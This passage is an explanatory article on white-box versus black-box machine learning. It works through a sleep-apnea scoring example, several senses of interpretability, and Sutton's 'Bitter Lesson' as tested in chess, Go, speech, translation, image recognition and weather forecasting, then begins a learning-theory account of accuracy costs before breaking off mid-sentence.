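# White-box versus black-box machine learning: why empirical scaling outpaced interpretable models

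## What white-box and black-box models are

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples, so a programmer doesn't have to write it. The resulting model is a formula or procedure that takes inputs, such as a patient's age and weight, and returns an output, such as a prediction that the patient has a certain disease. In a white-box model, such as a points-based score or a small decision tree, a person can read and check the steps from input to output. A black-box model is too large or complex for a person to follow, even when every number in it is visible. Large neural networks are the usual example. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model reaches its outputs.

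Over several decades, black-box models took the lead in vision, speech, language and games. But white-box models remained competitive on many problems with tabular data (rows and columns with named features, such as loan or patient records).

Both kinds of model contain parameters, which are numbers set during training. A training program runs the model on examples with known answers, combines its errors into a single score called the loss, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. For a yes-or-no prediction, the simplest loss is the share of examples the model gets wrong. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next, averaged over many pieces and measured in nats. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, and a probability of one gives a loss of zero. Training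 compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOPs.

A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a model will do well on new ones, because it can store the answers if it has enough parameters. Researchers therefore hold out some examples, called the test set, and judge the model on those.

### One patient, two models

Sleep apnea is a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, worked with a hospital sleep laboratory in Boston to produce a screening score for it from 1,922 patient records, each with 33 yes-or-no features. The physicians required that the score raise false alarms for at most 20% of patients without apnea, use at most five features, and not contradict established medicine by, for example, subtracting points for high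 blood pressure. A program then ran for an hour, searching for the whole-number points from −10 to 10 that caught the most cases under those conditions.

One example is a 62-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a body mass index (BMI) of 32. The score predicts apnea for any total above 1.

| Feature | Points | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 4 | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 4 | 4 |
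| BMI 30 or over | 2 | 2 |
| BMI 40 or over | 2 more | 0 |
| Female | −6 | −6 |
| Total | | 4 |

Her total is 4, so the model predicts apnea. Anyone can redo the sum and see how different inputs would change it. Without high blood pressure, she would score 0 and the prediction would flip. With a BMI of 28, she would score 2 and the model would still predict apnea.

A neural network can take the same five answers, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. It consists of layers of units, often called neurons. Each unit multiplies every input by a separate parameter, called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose one unit has the weights 0.8, −0.3, 0.5, 1.1 and −0.7, and the constant 0.1. For this patient it computes 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.5 + 0 − 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.4. Two layers of 100 such units and a single output unit have 10,801 parameters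 in total. The training algorithm starts them at random values, then repeatedly calculates whether a small increase in each one would raise or lower the loss, and moves each slightly in the direction that lowers it. After training, the output unit might return 0.81, meaning an 81% chance of apnea.

Each step in the network is arithmetic as simple as the score's. But nobody assigned the 0.4 a medical meaning, it feeds into 100 further units, and no short part of the calculation explains the 0.81.

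A network this small is not very opaque. Its five answers allow only 24 combinations (a BMI over 40 is also over 30), so a doctor could print the output for each one on a card and check them all. With all 33 features, there are up to 8.6 billion combinations, too many to list and check. Opacity therefore depends on the size of the input as well as the size of the model.

Ustun and Rudin also tested a black box, a support vector machine with a curved decision boundary, which classifies a new patient by similarity to stored ones. They did not test a neural network. They trained each method ten times, holding back a different tenth of the records as the test set each time. On average, the score caught 61.4% of the apnea cases, with false alarms for 20.9% of the patients without apnea. The black box used all 33 features and caught 64.3%, with false alarms for 20.8%. The three-point gap is small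 compared with the variation between rounds, in which the score caught between 55.5% and 68.8% of cases. Ustun and Rudin also noted that the way they chose settings for the rival methods may have favoured those methods. On this problem, then, using a readable model reduced accuracy only a little, if at all.

### Three senses of transparency

Understanding a model is harder to define than the sleep score example suggests. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers used "interpretability" to mean several different things, and distinguished three senses in which a model can be transparent.

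The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can work through the whole calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. The sleep score easily meets this standard. Size matters more than the type of model. Lipton pointed out that a linear model with very many terms, or a very deep decision tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Trees are hard to classify because a tree twelve questions deep can have 4,096 endings, but any one patient passes through only twelve questions.

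Decomposability is a weaker standard that requires each input, parameter and calculation to have a plain meaning of its own, as the 4 points for high blood pressure do. A generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one separately plotted curve per feature, can meet this standard even if its sums would be tedious to do by hand. Lipton warned against accepting such meanings uncritically. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. A person who correctly understands the weight's role in the model may therefore still draw the wrong conclusion about flu.

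Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep networks. Their training methods clearly work, but nobody could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem.

Later writers have arranged these senses differently. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats them as nested levels, so that any model a person can simulate also has meaningful parts and a transparent algorithm. The nesting looks doubtful, because a person could still add up the sleep score if "high blood pressure" were renamed "variable 7", even though that part would have lost its meaning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) sorts readable methods by the same three labels but uses "algorithmic transparency" to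 mean an open process from input to output, which is not what Lipton meant. A white-box model must be simulatable or decomposable. A well-understood learning procedure is welcome, but it does not by itself let anyone check a prediction.

### Explanations added afterwards

A different approach leaves the black box as it is and adds an explanation. Lipton lists the common forms: a sentence of text, a heat map of the parts of an image that most affected the output, a set of similar past cases, or a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a particular input. The advantage of this approach is that it doesn't reduce the model's accuracy.

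Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objected that such explanations cannot be fully faithful. An explanation that always matched the black box could replace it. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the user does not know which. An explanation can also match the predictions but misstate the reasons for them. Models that predict re-arrest typically use age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in American data. An explanation that imitates such a model could therefore attribute a man's predicted arrest to his race, although the original model never used race. Heat maps show where the relevant pixels are but not what the network does with them. Rudin shows a photograph whose heat map for the label "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as its heat map for "transverse flute".

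Ustun and Rudin's medical partners summarized the sleep score as predicting apnea for a woman if her BMI is at least 40 and she either is 60 or over or has high blood pressure. The 62-year-old above has a BMI of 32, so she doesn't meet this rule, yet the score gives her 4 points and predicts apnea. Any woman of 60 or over with high blood pressure scores at least 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, whatever her weight, which is enough to predict apnea. The summary is therefore wrong for all of these women whose BMI is under 40. This error takes a minute to find with the table, but could have gone unnoticed for years if the model were a black box.

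Rudin also points out that people use "black box" for models that are merely kept secret for legal or business reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict re-offending. Its documentation suggests that people could understand it if its owner published it, whereas a network with billions of parameters would remain opaque even if published.

Lipton observed, however, that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. They can only explain their decisions after the fact, and the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that made the decision. A strict demand for readable models could rule out any system that matches people on complex tasks.

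### Readability and hand-built structure

Whether a person can read a model is a separate question from how much hand-built structure it contains, meaning knowledge of the problem that designers put in instead of letting training find it in data. Readable and unreadable models both exist with much hand-built structure and with little. Discussions often confuse the two questions, and the definitions make this easy to do. Rudin, for example, counts a model as interpretable if its form makes it useful to someone or if it obeys structural knowledge of the field, such as the laws of physics.

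| | Little built in | Some or much built in |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Small decision tree learned from data | Physics-based weather model |
| Opaque | Transformer | Convolutional network |

A small decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions that the training program chooses using the data. The designers supply little more than the list of features. The designers of a physics-based weather model specify nearly all of it. They write the equations for the motion, heat and moisture of the air, and a computer solves them over a grid. The model is decomposable because a meteorologist can read each equation, but it is not simulatable because nobody could step through a whole forecast by hand.

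A convolutional network, the type that came to dominate image recognition in the 2010s, slides small filters across a picture. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels on a grey image needs nine weights, while a unit connected to every pixel of a 224-by-224 image would need 50,176. The filter needs fewer weights because the designers built in two assumptions, that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Even with these assumptions, the trained network is opaque. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has fewer built-in assumptions. It computes from the text how strongly each piece should draw on the others, and its designers specify the order of the pieces but not grammar or meanings.

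When a field moves from hand-written grammar rules to a transformer, it gives up both readability and hand-built structure, so the improvement alone cannot show which of the two had been limiting performance. Richard Sutton's much-cited 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" is about built-in human knowledge and only indirectly about readability.

### The position in late 2026

The strongest general-purpose AI systems are all black boxes. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that the makers of these systems admit they don't fully understand them. Readable models are still widely used on tabular data. Physicians rely on points-based scores for many serious conditions, and Lipton cites the credit-scoring company FICO, which chose a simple linear method partly for its interpretability. Billa and colleagues describe readable models as increasingly common in healthcare, finance and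 law, but give no usage figures.

Researchers disagree about how opaque large language models are. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that researchers can now understand most of the neurons in these models. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) have one main job. Others were more sceptical. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the understood share of top models' inner workings below 0.01%. The blogger inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each piece of text to limit the rise in its loss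 to 2.9%. As models in the Gemma 3 family grew, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

Large models are black boxes for now. Cammarata's claim is about decomposability. If it holds up, it would change what people can learn about these networks, but someone who knew what every neuron does still couldn't follow them all to an answer.

The literature offers two main explanations for why black-box models pulled far ahead in some fields and only slightly ahead in others. One is that if a model doesn't have to be readable, its designer has far more models to choose from, and the best of these must fit the training data at least as well as the best readable one. The statistician Leo Breiman made a version of this argument in 2001, when he contrasted two cultures of modelling. Rudin disputes that readable models need be less accurate, but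 agrees that they usually take more computation and expertise to build.

The other answer is that black-box models gain more from scale. The physicians' limits on the sleep score leave so few possibilities that under 50 bits, about six typed characters, can identify the score the program picked. Data from a million more patients would make that choice more reliable, but the limits would still rule out a sixth feature. The small network described above can already hold about 346,000 bits, at the usual 32 per parameter, and its designers can enlarge it whenever they have more data and computing power to train it.

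## The historical record in five fields

The case for scale rests largely on history. Its best-known statement is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay by a founder of reinforcement learning. The essay reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation beat methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin". It gives few dates and no measurements, so its examples need more detail before anyone can judge them.

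### Sutton's argument

Sutton starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. If the price halves every two years, a fixed budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years and about 1,000 times as much after twenty. A research project is too short for this to matter much, so researchers treat their computing power as fixed, and adding their own knowledge of the problem looks like the only way to improve.

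He grants that a system could use both human knowledge and massive computation. But he argues that in practice, working on one takes time away from the other, and that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it harder to scale.

In "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton draws a four-step pattern from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers first build their knowledge into their systems. This always helps at first, but the improvement later levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way. The breakthrough then comes from an opposing approach that scales up search (examining many possible continuations) or learning. Sutton advises researchers to build in only methods for discovering things, not what people have already discovered.

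Sutton bases this advice on his view that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex" because they reflect a complex world. This is the closest he comes to discussing readability. If he is right, any model short enough for a person to read has left something out, though he does not draw that conclusion himself.

### Chess

Deep Blue, an IBM machine, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997. It chose its moves by search. A program of this type lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers and so on, then scores the position at the end of each sequence with a formula called the evaluation function. It works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side chooses its best move. Alpha-beta pruning avoids most of this work. If one move guarantees an even position, and the program finds a reply to a second move that wins the opponent a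 rook, it can drop the second move without checking the other replies.

According to slides from the Hot Chips engineering conference, the 1997 version of Deep Blue had 480 special chess chips and examined an average of 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in a three-minute move. The slides also give a design aim of including every evaluation term found in chess books. The 1996 version, which lost to Kasparov, had 216 chips and an evaluation function with about 6,400 features, compared with about 8,000 in 1997. Because IBM had added both computing power and hand-built structure, the 1997 win doesn't show how much each contributed.

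Researchers at the time divided the credit differently. Deep Blue's builders, Murray Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), attributed the win to its chips, parallel search, complex evaluation function and database of grandmaster games, among other causes. Fogel, Hays and colleagues (2004), in *A Self Learning Evolutionary Chess Program*, attributed the progress of chess programs mostly to faster hardware. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, credited progress across game programs to better understanding of the problems, new algorithms and hardware.

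Deep Blue also fits badly into a contrast between white-box and black-box models. Each of its 8,000 features had a meaning in chess and its search followed written rules, so it was decomposable in Lipton's sense, although nobody could have worked through 36 billion positions. It supports the claim that compute beats knowledge, with the reservation that its features encoded chess knowledge, but it doesn't support the claim that opaque models beat readable ones.

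Better evidence on readability came 23 years later from Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program. Its evaluation function combined chess concepts that experts had written by hand and volunteers had tuned through huge numbers of test games. On 6 August 2020, the developers added a small neural network that scores positions from basic inputs, as Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains. The same alpha-beta search could use either evaluation.

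SamCopeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version, with the network, examined about half as many positions a second. It still played better, by at least 80 Elo points according to the Chess Programming Wiki. A player rated *d* Elo points higher can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the available points, which is about 61% for an 80-point lead. By August 2023, when the developers deleted the handwritten function, it was about 250 points behind, according to the documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. A 250-point lead gives an expected score of about 81%.

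This comes close to a controlled experiment, because the developers replaced a readable part with an opaque one and kept the search. But they trained the network on scores from moderately deep searches, which at first used the handwritten function, so some of the experts' knowledge passed into the network. The gap may also have widened later partly because most of the developers' effort had moved to the network.

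### Go

The method behind Deep Blue failed in Go for decades. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, against about 35 in chess, and nobody could write a good evaluation function. Programs full of hand-written patterns still played at the level of weak amateurs. Go programs improved markedly after 2006, when programmers began to judge positions by playing out many semi-random games from them and concentrating on the moves that did best.

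DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks to tree search. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver et al., 2016) describes how the team first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions. They then improved it by having it play against itself, and trained another network to estimate who would win. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and in March 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1.

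AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, was published in October 2017 and used no human games. It started from random play and repeated a loop. The network suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning, a search used these estimates to find better moves, and training then adjusted the network to better predict the moves the search selected and the result of the game. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. It ran on 4 of Google's specialised chips, while the earlier version had used 48.

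Some of the improvement came from changes to the network rather than from training without human games. DeepMind had switched to a newer type of network, which added over 600 Elo points in its tests, and had merged the two networks into one, which added about 600 more. To isolate the effect of the training data, the team also trained the new network on human games alone. This version predicted professional moves better than the self-taught network, but the self-taught network was beating it within a day of training.

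AlphaZero applied the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, which still used a handwritten evaluation function, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Most of its computation took place during training rather than during the match, and DeepMind used 5,000 chips just to generate practice games.

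AlphaGo and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, were both black boxes, so the Go record is strong evidence about the value of human knowledge but almost no evidence about interpretability.

### Speech and translation

In the early 1970s the American defence research agency, now called DARPA, paid several groups to build systems that could understand spoken sentences with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Most of the systems combined separate modules of knowledge about sounds, words and grammar. Dennis Klatt reported in a 1977 review that the best system, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, understood 95% of its test sentences, while one from the engineering firm BBN understood 44% on a different and probably harder task.

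Harpy is a better example of search beating elaborate reasoning than of learning beating knowledge. Its designers put in pronunciations and grammar by hand, then compiled everything into a single network of about 15,000 states, which a program could search in a uniform way. Sutton's description of this contest as a win for statistical methods over human knowledge is therefore only partly right.

Statistical methods called hidden Markov models took over speech recognition during the 1980s. A hidden Markov model treats speech as a sequence of hidden states, each representing part of a speech sound. Training on recordings estimates how likely each state is to follow another and what each state tends to sound like. To recognise a sentence, the program looks for the words *W* that maximise P(sound | *W*) × P(*W*), where a separate model of word order supplies P(*W*).

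Around 2010 researchers kept this framework but began using a deep neural network, instead of a mixture of bell curves, to model the sound of each state. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton et al., 2012) compared the two on recorded telephone conversations. After training on 309 hours of speech, the bell-curve model got 27.4% of words wrong and the network 18.5%. The bell-curve model needed about 2,000 hours to reach 18.6%. By 2016 Microsoft had reduced the error on the same test to about 5.9%, roughly the rate of professional transcribers.

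The network evidently made better use of the same data. But the model it replaced was hardly a white box. Although its states had recognisable names, it relied on hundreds of thousands of bell curves that a computer had fitted.

Machine translation went through similar stages, though its middle stage was easier to inspect. Early commercial systems, such as Systran's, used dictionaries and grammar rules written by linguists. In the late 1980s, IBM researchers began instead to estimate translation probabilities from Canadian parliamentary proceedings, which exist in English and French. Later statistical systems stored millions of phrase pairs with probabilities for each. A person could look up the entry for "maison bleue" and correct it, but could not follow how millions of entries and a word-order model combined to produce a sentence.

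The usual measure of machine translation quality is BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with human translations. In a 2005 evaluation by the American standards institute NIST, Google's statistical system scored 51.3 for Arabic to English and Systran's rule-based system scored 10.8. That gap exaggerates the difference in quality, because BLEU gives low scores to rule-based translations that human judges rate well, as Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn showed in 2006.

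Google began replacing its phrase-based system with a neural network in 2016. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu and colleagues (2016) had people rate translations of isolated simple sentences and found about 60% fewer errors on average than with the phrase-based system. The switch removed the readable entries about a decade after translation systems had dropped hand-written rules, and quality rose with both changes.

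### Image recognition

The ImageNet contest required programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. A program could name five categories per photograph, and its answer counted as an error if none was right.

The best early entries began with features designed by hand. One of these, SIFT, divides an image patch into a 4-by-4 grid and records how strongly brightness changes in eight directions within each cell, which gives 128 numbers. The program then summarised all the patches in one long list of numbers and passed it to a fairly simple classifier. The winners' error rates were 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011.

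In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered the ImageNet competition with a convolutional network of 60 million parameters, later known as AlexNet, and won with a top-5 error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up, which used hand-designed features, had an error rate of 26.2%. The winning entry averaged seven networks, two of which had been trained on extra images. Without those two, the error rate was 16.4%, so the extra images explain little of the lead.

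This fits Sutton's pattern well, including the levelling-off. Researchers had trained convolutional networks since the 1980s, and the approach became dominant only once a large labelled dataset was available, along with graphics chips that could train a network of that size in under a week. But the team also contributed new design choices, including ways to stop such a large network from memorising its examples. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever himself puts the age of scaling at 2020 to 2025 rather than starting it with AlexNet, and calls the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research.

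Vision systems, too, were already mostly unreadable before the change. An engineer could explain what SIFT measured, but the classifier used many thousands of numbers per picture, and no one could trace how it got from a photograph to the word "leopard".

### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is a useful test because Sutton did not choose it and the field changed after he wrote. It also allows a direct comparison between a white-box model and a black box. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has long run a physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). A learned model instead trains on decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead, without using equations for the atmosphere. It then uses its own prediction as the next input to forecast further ahead.

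The Korean review *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나* (Lee, 2026) lists the main early results. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat ECMWF's best single physical forecast on over 90% of 1,380 measures. In 2024, DeepMind's GenCast beat ECMWF's ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points, on 97.2% of 1,320 measures.

Weather services have since begun using such models daily. ECMWF launched the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) on 25 February 2025 and an ensemble version on 1 July. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, found that AIFS forecasts several days ahead typically had errors 5–15% lower than the physical model's. Its rainfall forecasts were about 10% better, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra notice. In slides for its users, ECMWF (2026) compared the overall gain to ten years of research and development. Version 2, which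 ECMWF (2026) introduced in May, also forecasts waves and snow cover better than the physical model. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the company's learned forecasts can give an extra day of warning of tropical cyclones.

In weather forecasting, the physical model needs a supercomputer for every forecast and the learned model needs far less computation, the reverse of what Sutton's argument might suggest. ECMWF (2025) estimates that AIFS uses about 1,000 times less energy per forecast, and Lee reports that the American weather service's learned model needs 0.3% of the computing resources of its physical counterpart. Training requires additional computation, but GraphCast's took only about four weeks on 32 chips. Weather forecasting therefore supports learning over hand-built structure, even though physical models had also benefited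 from cheaper computation for decades.

The physical model had not levelled off either. Haiden and Chevallier report that an upgrade in November 2024 brought the largest single improvement in its upper-air ensemble forecasts since 2011. The physical model also keeps some advantages. AIFS places cyclones more accurately but makes them too weak, and it works on a grid of 31 km, against 9 km for the IFS. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the IFS indispensable for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere to the rest of the Earth system. The resolution gap is closing elsewhere, though. *WeatherNext 3*, from Google DeepMind, predicts surface weather on a grid of about 11 km.

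#### The dispute over records

A model trained on past weather might fail on weather unlike any in its training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested this on every case in 2020 in which temperature or wind on land broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Across all weather, most of the learned models they tested had lower errors than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast. On the record-breaking cases, HRES did better at nearly all lead times.

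The learned models underestimated record-breaking heat, and their error grew almost in proportion to the margin over the previous record. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because physical equations still hold at temperatures nobody has measured, while a network essentially interpolates between past examples.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues objected in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (October 2026) that the comparison was unfair. The learned models in Zhang's test give a single forecast, and their training minimises squared error, which rewards forecasting the average. Suppose 34°C and 42°C are equally likely tomorrow. A forecast of 38°C has a squared error of 16 either way, while a forecast of 42°C has an error of 0 or 64, which averages 32. The trained model will therefore forecast 38°C and miss the record even if its estimated probabilities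 are perfect. HRES simulates one possible future, so it will sometimes forecast 42°C.

Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensemble forecasts, which give probabilities, for heat during 2022. Their main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability of an event and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. For record heat three days ahead, Google's learned WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the IFS ensemble. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the IFS ensemble, against 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the IFS figure to 9–16%, so much of that gap came from a bias that forecasters can fix. WeatherNext 2 still had a better Brier score than the corrected IFS ensemble.

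The answer depends partly on which data the forecasts are checked against. ECMWF has two reconstructions of the weather of 2022, one with 622,799 record-breaking cases and the other with 795,818, and only 317,268 cases appear in both. The learned models clearly did better when Wessel and colleagues used one reconstruction, but the results were mixed with the other. The learned models also did better when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, with WeatherNext 2 ahead by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours.

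*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reaches a similar result by a different method. It converts single forecasts into probabilities before scoring them, and finds that GraphCast and FuXi, two of the models in Zhang's test, are more informative about extremes than HRES in most settings. Record heat now looks like a weak argument for the physical model. There is less evidence on cold records and storm strength. Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now also testing probabilistic models.

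#### How much physics the learned models still use

*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) notes that most learned weather models depend on physics-based products in two ways. They train on a reconstruction of past weather in which a physical model fills the gaps between observations, and they start each forecast from a physical model's estimate of current weather.

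This dependence causes trouble when the physical model changes. After one update altered the soil moisture that AIFS starts from, AIFS produced blobs of rain far from any real weather system, which ECMWF (2026) nicknamed "rain pox". The IFS upgrade of May 2026 also made AIFS forecasts worse. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) retrained AIFS with five months of data from the new system. This helped, but temperature errors in parts of the Arctic, measured against ECMWF's own analysis, remained about 30% larger than before the upgrade. ECMWF has also built a few physical limits into AIFS, such as preventing negative rainfall values.

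ECMWF is trying to remove the dependence on the physical model. *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that trains only on observations and starts each forecast from the latest 30 hours of them. It has run daily in real time but is not yet operational. If it comes to match AIFS, the physical model will no longer be needed for training either.

### Objections to the lesson

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human design had only moved to other parts of the system. People no longer wrote rules for recognising objects, but they designed convolution, which has built-in assumptions about pictures, chose the architecture, and assembled and labelled the training set. Brooks mentions a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, but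 the network had not learned to recover an object's true colour from pixels. In his view, collecting and labelling enough pictures to teach it this would build in human knowledge just as much as programming it would.

The cases partly support him. The first neural networks in Stockfish learned from a handwritten evaluation, translation systems learned from human translators, and weather models learned from physics. But Sutton already says in his essay that modern vision systems keep convolution and certain invariances. The two men mostly agree on what was built in, but disagree on whether it was minor or central. AlphaGo Zero suggests that the built-in part can be made much smaller, and vision transformers later dropped most of convolution's assumptions as well.

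The kind of knowledge built into a model may matter more than the amount. One commenter on Brooks's essay proposed building in constraints that exclude wrong solutions without excluding right ones, such as the assumption that a cat remains a cat when it moves across the picture. A fixed list of useful edge patterns can exclude right solutions, because the best patterns may be missing from it.

Brooks also thought the approach was too expensive to continue, because chips were improving more slowly and training already cost more than universities could pay. Training runs have kept growing since 2019, contrary to what he expected, but part of that growth came from companies spending far more on them. Sutton's premise that computation gets cheaper does not explain that part of the growth.

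Another problem is that Sutton chose only successes. A compute-heavy method that failed would not have become famous enough to include. Alpha-beta search in Go, for example, failed despite decades of faster hardware. DeLong, in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts the lesson for problems that resemble search and learning with very large amounts of data, and asks where those problems end. The five fields here all have plentiful data or an easy way to generate it, whereas more computation would not have given the sleep laboratory in Boston more patients.

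Stockfish and weather forecasting partly answer this objection, since both changed after the essay appeared. But people discuss these cases because the learned models won. A fair count would need a list of fields chosen in advance, including those where nothing dramatic happened.

Sutton has become more guarded. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in September 2025, he said that large language models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", because they learn from what people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel asked why a language model could not be the starting point for such a system. Sutton said it could be in principle, but that in practice researchers have always become locked into the approach based on human knowledge. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel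 later compared human text to fossil fuel, which is not renewable but whose use did not lead civilisation to a dead end.

AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero are the obvious precedent for Sutton's prediction, but Go offers a clear winner after every game and unlimited practice, and few uses of language offer either. The meaning of his lesson also depends on whether learning from human text counts as building in knowledge. If it does, language models, the most prominent product of scaling, are at best an awkward example of the lesson. If it does not, the lesson applies only to knowledge that designers put in by hand. In the same interview, Sutton called the lesson an observation about one 70-year period that need not hold for the next 70, which is a much weaker claim than the one in his essay.

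### What the cases can show about causes

Set side by side, the changes in hand-built structure and in readability show how few of the famous cases bear on readability at all.

| Change | Hand-built structure | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1996 to 1997 | Increased | About the same |
| Stockfish's evaluation, 2020 | Reduced | Lost |
| AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero | Reduced | Already absent |
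| Speech, bell curves to networks | Slightly reduced | Mostly absent already |
| Translation, rules to phrase pairs | Reduced | Partly lost |
| Translation, phrase pairs to networks | Reduced | Lost |
| ImageNet, 2012 | Reduced | Mostly absent already |
| Weather, physical to learned | Reduced | Lost |

In every case where models became less readable, they also lost hand-built structure, so it is unclear which change improved performance. The AlphaGo Zero and ImageNet cases are more informative because performance rose when designers built in less structure, even though there was little readability left to lose. This suggests that the hand-built structure was limiting performance. No case shows an improvement from giving up readability alone.

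History is good evidence about timing but poor evidence about what would have happened otherwise. Convolutional networks took more than twenty years to win, mainly because data and fast chips were lacking. But no one used 5,000 chips to train a readable evaluation function for Go, and researchers tend to abandon an older method once a black box wins, so its later potential goes unmeasured. Stockfish is the closest to a fair comparison, because volunteers had spent years improving its readable evaluation function. Even there, the network beat one particular set of human chess concepts, which may not have been the best readable function a computer could find.

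## Theory: when limiting a model costs accuracy

None of the historical cases isolates the accuracy lost by requiring a model to be readable. Learning theory defines this loss exactly and gives conditions under which it disappears.

Interpretability has no agreed definition, so *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) treats it as a restriction on a set of candidate models. Someone marks each candidate as readable or not, and training may choose only among the readable ones. The results hold for any way of marking the models that doesn't use the training data, so they would apply equally to a limit on memory or a ban on negative weights.

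### Where avoidable error comes from

Two patients can give identical answers on a form even though only one of them has sleep apnea. No model that uses only the form can be right about both. Statisticians call this unavoidable part of the error "noise".

The rest is avoidable in principle. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split it into three parts:

avoidable error = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

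Approximation error remains when even the best model of the permitted form is wrong. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship has this error, however much data there is. Estimation error comes from having too few examples to identify that best model, since another model may fit the training examples better by chance. Optimisation error occurs when the search stops before finding the model that best fits the training examples.

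Restricting the choice to readable models can never lower the approximation error, because the full set of models already contains every readable one. It can lower the estimation error, because fewer candidates could do well by luck. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that readability can reduce accuracy, leave it unchanged or even improve it, depending on which change is larger. The split between approximation and estimation error resembles the better-known one between bias and variance, but *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) notes that the two are not identical.

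### A worked example

Suppose two models each predict a number by adding up weighted features. The limited model has 10 parameters and an approximation error of 0.08. The flexible model has 1,000 parameters and no approximation error. Both are trained by least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest average squared error on the training examples. A computer can find these weights exactly, so neither model has any optimisation error.

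For least squares, the estimation error is roughly

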